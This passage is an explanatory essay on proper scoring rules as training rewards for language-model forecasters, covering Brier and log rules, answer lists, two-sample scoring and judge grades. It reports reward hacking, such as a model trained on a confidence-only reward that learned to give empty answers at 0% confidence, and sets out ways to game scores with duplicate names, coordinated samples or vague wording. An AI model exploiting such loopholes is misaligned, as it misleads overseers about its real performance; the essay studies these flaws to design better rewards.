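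A larger bonus for a right answer preserves the incentive to report honestly. With a second point added, the expected score is p + 2pq − q². This is still highest at q = p, where it equals p + p², which also grows with p.

The log score cannot be repaired like this, because its penalty for a right answer has no upper limit as the stated probability falls towards zero. With one point for accuracy, a right answer scores 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The honest report then expects

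p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A forecaster whose best answer is less likely than that does better with a deliberate wrong answer at 0%. Raising the bonus to 3 points lowers the cut-off to about 0.13, and no finite bonus removes it. Limiting the stated probabilities would help, since the proof covers any proper rule with bounded penalties. If forecasters could go no lower than 0.1% and no higher than 99.9%, a bonus of about 7 points would be enough.

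The table gives expected scores for answers reported with their true probabilities.

| Report | Confidence-only | Repaired Brier | Repaired Brier plus 1 if right | Log plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| B, 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.31 |
| C, 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| A teapot, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Models that learn to give up

Damani and colleagues tried these rewards on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error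 is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence-only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Repaired Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Log plus 1 if right | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

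The confidence-only run started from the model that had already been trained for correctness, which could answer 63% of the questions. During the run, it learned to submit empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated even though it got nothing right. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model learned this loophole without being told about it.

The same reward worked much better in another run, where Damani and colleagues let it change only the part of the text where the model assesses its confidence, not the reasoning or the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. This fits the algebra, since the confidence-only rule is proper whenever someone or something else picks the answer.

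The repaired rule lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar questions the error was still large, at 0.21, but less than half that of the model trained only for correctness. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reward rather than from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that it encouraged. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The error of the model trained with the repaired rule rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when they prevented it from doing this analysis.

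They also tried a reward for admitting ignorance, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. It produced the same accuracy as the repaired rule and a calibration error of 0.31. Like any reward with a single threshold, it doesn't distinguish between confidence levels on the same side of the threshold, such as 60% and 90%.

The log reward should have encouraged deliberate wrong answers, but the model kept giving real answers on HotpotQA. To test whether the problem could occur, the researchers built a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five previous draws and had to predict the next one, or it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. Under the repaired Brier rule, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. Under the log reward, it answered −1 almost always. The game differs from HotpotQA in ways that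 matter here. The best guess usually has a probability well below the 0.65 cut-off, and the instructions mention the −1 answer, so the model doesn't have to discover it. Forecasting questions resemble the game in that even a good forecaster's most likely answer often has a low probability.

### "Unknown" on forecasting questions

Under the repaired rule, a real guess scores higher on average than a nonsense answer, but on a hard question the difference is tiny. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns p² = 0.01 on average, while a nonsense answer earns 0. Chandak and colleagues found that this small difference mattered when they trained the language model Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight.

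Much of the work on that dataset went into keeping the answers out of the questions. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions, up to three per news article, and a second model checked them and kept at most one per article. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so the second model rewrote or rejected them, and a simple text search caught most of the ones it missed. Training the forecasting model on uncleaned questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. During training, the model received zero to five excerpts from news articles, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date.

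The researchers compared three rewards on 207 questions drawn from the July 2025 *Guardian*. Rewarding only right answers gave the model a negative average score under the repaired Brier rule, so it would have scored better by stating 0% every time. Training on the repaired rule alone improved both accuracy and the score, but in about 40% of its samples the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero. Adding a point for each right answer cut that share to about 4% and raised accuracy further, without lowering the repaired Brier score.

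In theory, the model trained on the repaired rule alone should never have written "Unknown" if it could produce any name with some chance of being right. Chandak and colleagues explain that when confidence is low, being right adds little to the reward, so the model has little incentive to explore. The training method compares several answers to the same question. Suppose half the answers are "Unknown, 0%" and half are "A, 10%", and that 10% is accurate. On nine questions out of ten, A is wrong and scores −0.01, so training favours "Unknown". On the tenth, A is right and scores 0.19, so training favours A. The average advantage of naming A is 0.01. With the extra point, A scores 1.19 on the tenth question and its average advantage is 0.11, eleven times as large.

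Overconfidence can make answering worse than saying "Unknown". The expected score, 2pq − q², is negative whenever the stated probability is more than twice the true one. A model that states 30% for an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.03, so "Unknown" is the better choice until it learns to state lower probabilities. If it stops guessing before then, it has no guesses left to calibrate. With the extra point, the same overconfident answer has an expected score of 0.07, and the model could state up to 43% before "Unknown" became the better choice.

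This may well have happened in the experiment, though Chandak and colleagues didn't test for it. The untrained model got 19.3% of answers right and averaged −0.009 under the repaired rule. A calibrated forecaster has an expected score of p², which is never negative, so the model's stated probabilities were probably too high. After training on 20,000 free-text questions, the model got 22.4% of answers right and averaged 0.086.

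For the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, the researchers used the extra point on the free-text questions. They also included about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and scored them with the ordinary Brier rule. These questions did not need the extra point, because the model only states the probability of "yes" and does not choose an answer. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better repaired Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters.

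For readers who want only firm predictions, Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below a chosen confidence, such as 10%, with "I do not know". The reader sets this threshold after the forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know it.

### The same best report, different lessons

The choice between proper rules matters even when the model has no answer to choose. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rules on yes-or-no questions, and the resulting models differed in more than calibration. In the table, lower squared error and higher log scores are better. The ranking column gives the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

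| Training rule | Squared error | Log score | Ranking | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The spherical rule divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. The two beta rules resemble the Brier score, but Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) puts more weight on probabilities near one half.

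Beta(8,8) did worst of the five on squared error and log score, probably because it barely penalizes misreporting low probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 5% but reports 15% loses an average of 0.01 compared with reporting honestly, as does one who believes 45% but reports 55%. Under Beta(8,8), the first loses about 0.00005 and the second about 0.015, 300 times as much. Only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so many honest forecasts should be low, in the range where this penalty is small. As with "Unknown", the honest report scores best, but its advantage is too small to have much effect in training.

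The gaps between the other four rules are small enough that they could be due to chance. The models wrote responses of very different lengths. The Beta(8,8) model wrote the most by far, but the extra length evidently didn't make up for a weak signal.

The log score is still not a good choice for free text. It did well on yes-or-no questions, where a model cannot give a nonsense answer. When the model picks its own answer, the log score's heavy penalty for giving a low probability to something true creates an incentive to give deliberately wrong answers.

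### Lists of answers

A single answer leaves out the forecaster's other guesses, and in their footnote Chandak and colleagues say that she should ideally report all of them. The repaired Brier rule extends easily to a list. Score each entry separately and add up the results. If the entries have true probabilities pᵢ and stated probabilities qᵢ, the expected total is

Σ (2pᵢqᵢ − qᵢ²),

which is highest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, and then equals Σ pᵢ². For "A, 50%; B, 30%; C, 20%" it comes to 0.38. The ordinary Brier score for the same honest forecast was −0.62, exactly one point lower, because this is the same rule with every unlisted name set to zero. If an outsider wins, the list scores −0.38, where the log score would be minus infinity.

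Every real possibility the forecaster adds raises her expected score, but one with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001. So she has reason to include her serious alternatives but almost no reason to list every name she can think of.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to produce such lists, with three entries and a confidence for each. The reward is one point for every right entry, minus the average squared gap between the confidences and the results. On HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing, the lists contained the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 23% for a model trained to give single answers and then asked for three. The first entry in the trained model's lists was right 19% of the time.

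The confidences were less successful. The lists missed the right answer more than 70% of the time, so their confidences should have added up to well under 1, but the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1. Its calibration error for the first entry was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with one confidence. The reward favours an honest total, and Puri and colleagues had expected that the model might learn this by trying different totals, but it didn't. Their instructions asked for exactly three answers and had no entry for "something else", which may have led the model to divide the full 100% among the three.

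An obvious improvement is to ask the forecaster for a remainder as well, so that she writes "A, 50%; B, 30%; someone else, 20%". But "someone else" should not earn points as an ordinary entry. If it did, she could write "someone else, 100%" and name nobody. Any winner would then count as "someone else", so she would be certain to earn a full point, compared with 0.38 for the honest list of three names. The log score has the same problem if it awards the logarithm of the remainder when an unlisted name wins.

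The remainder can go unscored. It is 1 minus the probabilities of the named entries, which the forecaster already has reason to state truthfully, so it will reflect her beliefs. Scoring it is also safe if another person fixes the list of names in advance, because the forecaster then can't decide what "someone else" covers.

When the number of possible answers is known, a forecaster can also list the k most likely answers with their probabilities, a format Resin (2023) studies in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*. The scorer divides the remaining probability equally among the unlisted answers and applies the Brier score to the completed forecast. Suppose there are ten candidates for prime minister. If a forecaster submits only "A, 50%", the scorer assigns each of the other nine 5.6%, and her expected Brier score is −0.72. Adding B raises it to about −0.66, and adding C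 raises it to −0.62. Resin proves that for a list of a given length, the honest list of the most likely answers has the best expected score, and that an honest longer list never has a lower expected score than an honest shorter one.

The method needs a safeguard against forecasters naming an answer they consider impossible. Suppose a question has four options, and a forecaster gives three of them 34%, 33% and 33% and knows that the fourth is impossible. Naming her favourite at 34% has an expected score of −0.74. Naming the impossible option at 0% leaves a third for each of the others and has a better expected score, −0.67. That report is informative, but it isn't her best guess. Resin therefore counts a list as valid only if no entry has a lower probability than the share left for each unlisted answer. With that condition, the method would suit WorldReasoner's multiple-choice questions, where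 the options are known.

Nobody knows how many possible answers an open question has. As the number grows, the share for each unlisted answer shrinks towards zero, and the method becomes the repaired Brier rule for lists, minus one point. So an even split over an endless number of possible answers gives every unnamed answer zero probability, which is the same assumption that looked false in the case of a single answer.

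### One answer under two names

Scoring entries separately creates a new way to cheat. Suppose the forecaster lists A twice, once under a short name and once under a full name, each at 50%, and the grader accepts both. Each entry has an expected score of 0.25, for a total of 0.50. She would expect only 0.25 from listing A once, and 0.38 from honestly listing A, B and C.

Puri and colleagues guard against repetition by giving zero reward if two entries are the same after the program standardises their wording. For questions with one right answer, they also withhold a separate reward for correct formatting if the confidences add up to more than 1. The first check would miss the same answer worded differently, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". This does little harm with exact matching, which they used for their medical questions, because only one wording can match the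 recorded answer, but a language model that grades by meaning would accept both.

The limit on the total doesn't help much either. The forecaster, who thinks A has a 50% chance, could list it under ten names at 10% each. The total is 100%, which the limit allows. Each entry has an expected score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09, so the ten together have an expected score of 0.90. If she splits the 100% equally among more names for A, her expected score gets closer to 1.

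The remedy is to merge equivalent entries and add up their probabilities before scoring. If the forecaster lists A twice at 50%, the merged entry has a probability of 100% and an expected score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 − 1² = 0. She does best when the probabilities she gives to all the names for A add up to 50%, and she gains nothing by using more than one name.

The grader has to merge every group of equivalent entries, including those that turn out to be wrong. If the grader merged only the entries that match the recorded outcome, a forecaster could raise her expected score by splitting an answer. Suppose she believes A has a 50% chance and lists it as two entries of 25%. If A is correct, the entries are merged and she scores 0.75, the same as for a single entry of 50%. If A is wrong, she loses only 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 instead of 0.25. Her expected score is then 0.31 instead of 0.25. To prevent this,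 the grader must compare the entries with each other, which means 45 pairs for a list of ten.

Entries can also overlap without meaning the same thing. "A, 50%" and "someone from the governing party, 80%" can both be honest answers, and if the grader accepts both when A wins, their combined score is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. Merging the entries cannot fix this, because their probabilities are for different events and adding them would give 130%. The question has to ask for entries at one level of detail, so that no two can be right at once.

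## Scoring a set of sampled answers

The rules for lists require the forecaster to write down probabilities. A language model can also express them through repeated answers, because it chooses its words partly at random. If an operator asks it the same question a hundred times, it might answer A fifty times, B thirty times and C twenty times. Those frequencies are a forecast, even though no answer contains a number, and a scoring rule can reward the model for their accuracy.

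### Two answers and one outcome

Two answers per question are enough. The operator runs the model twice, waits for the outcome and scores the pair:

- each answer that matches the outcome: 1
- the two answers match each other: −1

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-sample rule to evaluate language models whose probabilities nobody can compute directly. A pair of answers scores 1 if one is right. It also scores 1 if both are right, because the penalty for matching cancels the second point. Two different wrong answers score 0, and the same wrong answer twice scores −1.

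Suppose each run gives answer j with probability qⱼ, and the forecaster believes that j will happen with probability pⱼ. An answer matches the outcome with probability Σqⱼpⱼ, and two independent answers match each other with probability Σqⱼ². The expected score is therefore

2Σqⱼpⱼ − Σqⱼ² = Σpⱼ² − Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)².

The forecaster controls only the last sum, which is zero if every qⱼ equals pⱼ and positive otherwise. So the rule is strictly proper, and the forecaster does best by drawing each answer with the probability they believe it has. This is the Brier rule for lists, with sampling frequencies in place of stated probabilities. In the prime minister example, honest sampling has an expected score of 0.38, the same as the honest list. Always answering A has an expected score of 0, because the pair is equally likely to score 1 if A wins or −1 if A loses.

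*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) shows that the penalty for matching has to be exactly one point. If it were half a point, the prime minister forecaster would do best to answer A 67% of the time, B 27% and C 7%. A penalty of two points would make her spread her answers too evenly, at roughly 42%, 32% and 27%. Giving credit if any of several answers is right isn't proper either. In Fan's example, a forecaster with beliefs of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% who gets four tries does best to sample the answers about 51%, 33% and 16% of the time.

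### Keeping the runs apart

This analysis assumes that the two answers are independent. A forecaster who can coordinate them will submit A and B. One of the two is right with probability 0.8 and they never match, so the expected score is 0.8, more than twice the expected score for honest answers. The three-answer lists that Puri and colleagues trained a model to write would have this problem, because the model conditions each entry on the earlier ones.

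A person asked twice also remembers her first answer. An organiser could ask two people separately, but they may hold different beliefs or may have talked beforehand. Even a person who wanted to comply would need dice to answer B exactly 30% of the time, and writing down "30%" would be easier.

With software, the operator can start two copies from the same state, give them different random numbers and keep no memory between them. The copies must also be unable to tell which one they are. If one prompt contains "attempt 1" and the other "attempt 2", training on this score could teach the model to answer A to the first and B to the second. An agent that saves notes between runs, or sees what the other run searched for, could also learn to coordinate its answers.

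The operator also controls the temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. For answers one token long, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A model with honest probabilities would then answer A 66% of the time, and its expected score would fall from 0.38 to 0.34. At a temperature of zero, it would always answer A, and its expected score would be zero. The score applies to the model and its settings together, so the operator should test at the same temperature used for the forecasts readers will get.

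### How many answers to draw

Scoring two sampled answers gives the right incentive, but the score is noisy. For the honest forecaster in the prime minister example, the score on a single question averages 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.82. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on the observed results of actions, gives the general score for M answers as twice the share that match the outcome, minus the share of pairs that match each other. Increasing M reduces the noise, and the standard deviation in the example falls towards 0.25, which is the variation due to the election outcome.

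Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, show that applying the ordinary Brier score to the percentages from a set of sampled answers is improper for any number of draws. Squaring the raw frequencies counts every answer as matching itself, which leaves too little weight on matches between different draws. If the forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance, the best sampling frequency is about 5.6% with ten draws and zero with two. Counting only pairs of different draws fixes the problem.

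Frongillo and colleagues also work out which scores can be estimated from samples. With n draws, the expected score must be a polynomial of degree n or less in the model's probabilities. The Brier score contains squares, so it needs two draws from the model, plus one outcome. One draw is never enough for a strictly proper score. The log score isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws is enough, but they found a way to estimate it using a random number of draws.

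### Training on the score

The usual reward for right answers has no penalty for samples that match each other, so it favours always giving the most likely answer. Fan used this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. On one test set, accuracy on single answers rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among sixteen samples stayed at 83.6%. On a harder set, that share fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. The training had mostly made the model give answers it already favoured more often, including some wrong ones.

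Fan proposes using the two-sample reward for most of the training, but found a problem with the usual method of comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. An answer that matches others also lowers their rewards, which lowers the average and cancels part of the penalty for matching. With groups of eight, the model still gets a bonus for agreement, one seventh as large as in ordinary training. With groups of two, the penalty cancels completely. Rescaling the penalty term corrects this for groups of three or more.

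In one of Fan's simulations, ordinary training nearly eliminated the right answer on 21% of the problems where it had been in the minority, while the corrected reward did so on none. A simulation is weak evidence of how well the reward would work for a real model forecasting news events, but Fan designed it for a case close to forecasting, in which the model can't tell a set of questions apart and their right answers differ.

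### Answers that are nearly the same

The two-sample rule requires judging whether answers match, and the two answers must be compared with each other as leniently as they are compared with the outcome. If a language model accepts any wording of A's name as correct, but a program compares the two answers letter by letter, a forecaster who always answers A in different words avoids the penalty and has an expected score of 1.

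Shao and colleagues apply the two-sample rule to stretches of one to four tokens, and across their conventional models the resulting scores tracked the usual log loss closely (a correlation of −0.97). Whole sentences almost never match exactly, but one can replace matching with a measure of similarity, k. The score for answers x and x′ and outcome y becomes

k(x, y) + k(x′, y) − k(x, x′).

This is a kernel score. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025), which writes it with distances instead of similarities, explains that closeness to the outcome alone would favour a single collapsed forecast, and that the other term rewards admitting uncertainty. The expected score is a constant minus

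ΣᵢΣⱼ(qᵢ − pᵢ)(qⱼ − pⱼ)k(i, j).

The rule is proper if this double sum is never negative, and strictly proper if the sum is also zero only when the sampling frequencies equal the beliefs.

When a single answer was rewarded for similarity, the empty sentence "the coalition faces a decisive week" scored higher than predicting that the coalition would survive or predicting that it would collapse. The table gives the expected scores for three ways of sampling, using the same invented vectors and even odds. The first similarity measure is the cosine, and the second is a Gaussian kernel, here e raised to minus the squared distance.

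| What the forecaster samples | Cosine | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| "Survives" and "collapses", half each | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Always "a decisive week" | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| "A decisive week" 90%, a text with the opposite vector 10% | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Honest sampling now beats the empty sentence under both. But the cosine score depends only on the average vector, so a different mixture of answers with the same average scores as well as honest sampling. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning it distinguishes any two distributions of vectors, and *Triangular-Reference Schrödinger Bridges for Time Series Generation* (2026) uses it to compare generated and real data for that reason. The energy score, which Shao and colleagues use in training, replaces similarity with distance raised to a power. It is strictly proper for powers between 0 and 2, but at exactly 2 it also depends only on the average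 vector.

If the embedding model gives two predictions the same vector, no kernel can distinguish them. If the vectors are merely close, the score is strictly proper but penalizes misreporting only slightly. A forecaster who believes two outcomes are equally likely but samples them at 70 to 30 loses 0.08 under exact matching, but only 0.004 if the outcomes have a similarity of 0.95.

A language model could instead judge whether answers mean the same thing, but Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that its judgments may be inconsistent. For example, a lenient judge might equate "early July" with "mid-July" and "mid-July" with "late July", but not "early July" with "late July". A forecaster who is certain of mid-July then scores 1 by always saying "mid-July", but averages 1.5 by choosing at random between "early July" and "late July", because both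 answers are accepted and she incurs the penalty only half the time. Yu and colleagues sort answers into groups so that each answer belongs to only one. For scoring, it is safest to fix the groups before anyone answers, for example by asking for a calendar week.

### The probability of the outcome's own words

An operator who can see a model's internal probabilities can score it without sampling. Once A has won, the score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the sentence that records the outcome, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that the log score is the only strictly proper rule that needs just the probability of the observed text. The Brier score needs the probability of every possible text, and there are too many to list, so they apply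 it to each token's prediction separately. This is also strictly proper, and they tested it on translation and summarising.

These rules are proper over strings of words, though, and a reader cares about events. If a text describes only one event, its log score splits into two parts:

ln P(text) = ln P(event) + ln P(wording, given the event).

Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance and uses A's full name in a fifth of those answers. If the recorded answer uses the full name, the model scores ln 0.1 = −2.30, whereas scoring the event itself would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. A second model that gives A only a 30% chance but uses the full name half the time scores ln 0.15 = −1.90, which is higher only because its wording better matches the newspaper's style. Longer answers also score lower. Twenty extra tokens, each predicted at 90%, reduce the score as much as dividing the event's probability by eight.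 Methods that apply this score to other forecasters' texts have the same problem.

Averaging over the tokens removes the direct effect of length but leaves the effect of style. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested the average token probability as a measure of confidence in free-text answers and concluded that it reflects fluency. Its calibration error was 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 they got from the models' hedging words.

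One could instead sample answers, group them by meaning and take the logarithm of the frequency of the group that matches the outcome. But an outcome missing from the sample would score minus infinity, and the usual fix, setting a minimum probability, makes the score improper. *AlphaBet* gives a counterexample with a minimum of 0.001. The effect can add up on open questions. With that minimum, if a hundred unlikely outcomes each have a 0.05% chance, a forecaster loses nothing by giving them all zero, and gains about 0.05 on average by moving their combined 5% to the favourites.

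### Sampled frequencies and stated confidence

A model that answers A in half its runs may still write "A, 95%". The two-sample rule doesn't penalize the 95%, because it scores only the answers named. The repaired Brier rule rewards honest stated confidence but not honest sampling frequencies. Under it, a model that gives A a 50% chance scores best by stating 50% and answering A in every run.

Yu and colleagues studied a model trained with that rule. Its stated confidence varied between answers with the same meaning and did not track how often its answers agreed. The incentive makes some mismatch between confidence and agreement likely, but it doesn't explain why answers with the same meaning came with different percentages.

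Yu and colleagues' own method gives the usual reward for a right answer, and also rewards right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. They then estimate confidence from the spread of the samples. A Llama model's calibration error, averaged over four sets of factual questions, was 0.108 with this method and 0.163 with stated confidence under the repaired Brier rule. However, the reward is improper for forecasts. If its two parts have equal weights, the prime minister forecaster's expected reward is 0.94 for sampling honestly and 1 for always answering A.

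Studies of models without such training disagree about which signal is better. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 model variants on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, with ten samples per question. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the share of samples that agreed, hedging words, and finally stated percentages. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, worsened the calibration of sampling frequencies but improved that of stated confidence.

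Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got a different result on 100 trivia questions with two models. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% and 94% of the time, while agreement with three further samples did so only 77% and 79% of the time. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because three samples allow just four levels of agreement and ranking answers well is different from giving accurate percentages. The new result is also fragile because it rests on only 17 errors in total. Six of those errors had unanimous support from the samples, which the two-sample rule scores as −1.

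The two signals can differ widely. In some tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the models' token probabilities, and even further above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The originally planned method for training one of these models to state the confidence its samples implied failed, and only a later variant worked.

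The samples are useful even without a stated number. Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, used a kernel to measure how spread out a model's answers were. This measure predicted performance on two question sets better than existing methods did, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

A single sampled answer would be a poor forecast to show readers, since an honest model names B or C half the time. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe in a single text all the answers they might give and how likely each was. Even reasoning models did this badly when asked directly, but they could write a faithful summary when shown samples of their own answers. An operator could likewise sample several forecasts, have the model summarize them, and publish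 the summary, such as "probably A, perhaps B, less likely C". The two-sample rule would score only the sampled answers, so the summary would need a separate check against them.

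## Overall grades from a human or model judge

Matching works for short answers, but two three-page reports on a border dispute will never match each other or a newspaper's account of what happened. The usual substitute is a human or model judge who reads the whole text and gives it one grade, such as 7 out of 10. An editor does something like this when choosing which analyst to publish, as does a developer who has one model grade another's reports.

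The judge can grade the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, or wait and compare it with what happened. Neither method is a proper scoring rule, because early grading rewards text that the judge finds plausible and late grading rewards text that the judge can read as having come true, even if the forecaster doesn't believe it.

### Before the outcome and after it

Suppose the judge in the prime minister example gives B a 60% chance, A 30% and C 10%, and grades each prediction by how likely it seems. "B" gets 6 out of 10 and "A" gets 3. The forecaster thinks A is the most likely winner, but if she knows the judge's views she will write "B", even if she is certain of A, because her belief has no effect on the grade. Grades that don't depend on the outcome can be proper only if they are the same for every text. Otherwise the text with the highest grade is the best choice for all forecasters,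 whatever they believe.

Model judges are also poor at spotting errors when they don't have the correct answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), model judges read long analyses and decided whether the final answer was correct. They were right 55% of the time on average without the correct answer and 82% with it. A judge who grades a forecast before the outcome is known always works without the correct answer.

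If the judge waits for the outcome before grading, the forecaster's expected grade again depends on the forecaster's belief, as well as on the judge's habits. The table gives invented grades from a judge who is fairly generous to loose wording. The forecaster's probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Text | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A will win" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
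| "Probably A, perhaps B, less likely C" | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.9 |
| "The country will turn to a familiar face" | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 |

The second text is the honest one, but the third has the highest expected grade. If a stricter judge gave "a familiar face" 3 points whoever wins, the honest text would have the highest expected grade. So the best report depends on the judge. A judge could avoid this by extracting probabilities from the text and scoring them with a proper formula, but the result would no longer be an overall grade. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that neither an instructor's grades nor a model's are proper.

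### Wording that fits many outcomes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts, thinks prominent pundits have learned to write like the third row of the table. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says they describe a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, without giving its conditions, time frame or likelihood. They seem to take a risk, but nobody can later show that they were wrong. He considers this rational in a world full of surprises, since pundits need to keep their credibility with people who share their views. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) write that foreign policy scholars and practitioners also often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague.

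Grades can depend heavily on the judge, as they did for Ray Kurzweil's technology forecasts. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions for 2009 from a book Kurzweil published in 1999. One group rated predictions true or weakly true in 42% of its assessments, and another group did so in 30%. Slightly more than a tenth of each group's assessments were "cannot decide". Kurzweil's own counts were 102 right out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Luu (2022), in *Futurist Predictions*, checked a list that a supporter had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy and put the accuracy at 7%.

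These counts cover different lists, so only the 42% and 30% are directly comparable. Vague wording probably explains only part of that gap, because judges can also disagree about the facts, such as how common a technology had become. A set of 100 forecasts of innovations by the year 2000 provides better evidence on wording. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, judges rated about 45% of them accurate and agreed least about the ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

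A forecaster can also predict both outcomes. "The dispute could escalate, though a settlement remains possible" is true whatever happens. Priceonomics points out that "could" gives pundits plausible deniability when a prediction fails.

Leaving out the date has a similar effect. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 64% chance of happening within twenty years, and a prediction without a deadline never becomes false. Even a stated deadline helps little if the judge is lenient about timing. Kurzweil's count of 127 correct predictions includes 12 that were off by a year or two.

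Vague forecasts can still be honest and useful. Luu found the time frames in old forecasts by Microsoft's leaders too vague to score, but thought their general picture of the future was uncannily accurate. An overall grade cannot easily distinguish such a forecaster from one who is vague to be safe.

### Detail that makes a story convincing

Before the outcome is known, adding detail can make a forecast more convincing even though it makes it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland.

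The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended whenever both things happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. It appeared in other questions too:

| Event in 1983 | Alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations (with an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
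| 30% fall in US oil consumption (with a dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people (with a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The flood estimates came from 245 students, again in separate groups. *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that because each group saw only one of the statements, nothing prompted people to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". A more charitable explanation is that the added cause reminded people of something they had overlooked. Hearing about the earthquake may have been a good reason to think a flood more likely, but it wasn't a reason to think a flood caused by an earthquake more probable than a flood alone.

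Tversky and Kahneman asked people for probabilities rather than grades, but a judge who grades by plausibility is making much the same estimate. A forecaster who expects a suspension of diplomatic relations could therefore earn a better grade by adding an invasion that she doesn't expect.

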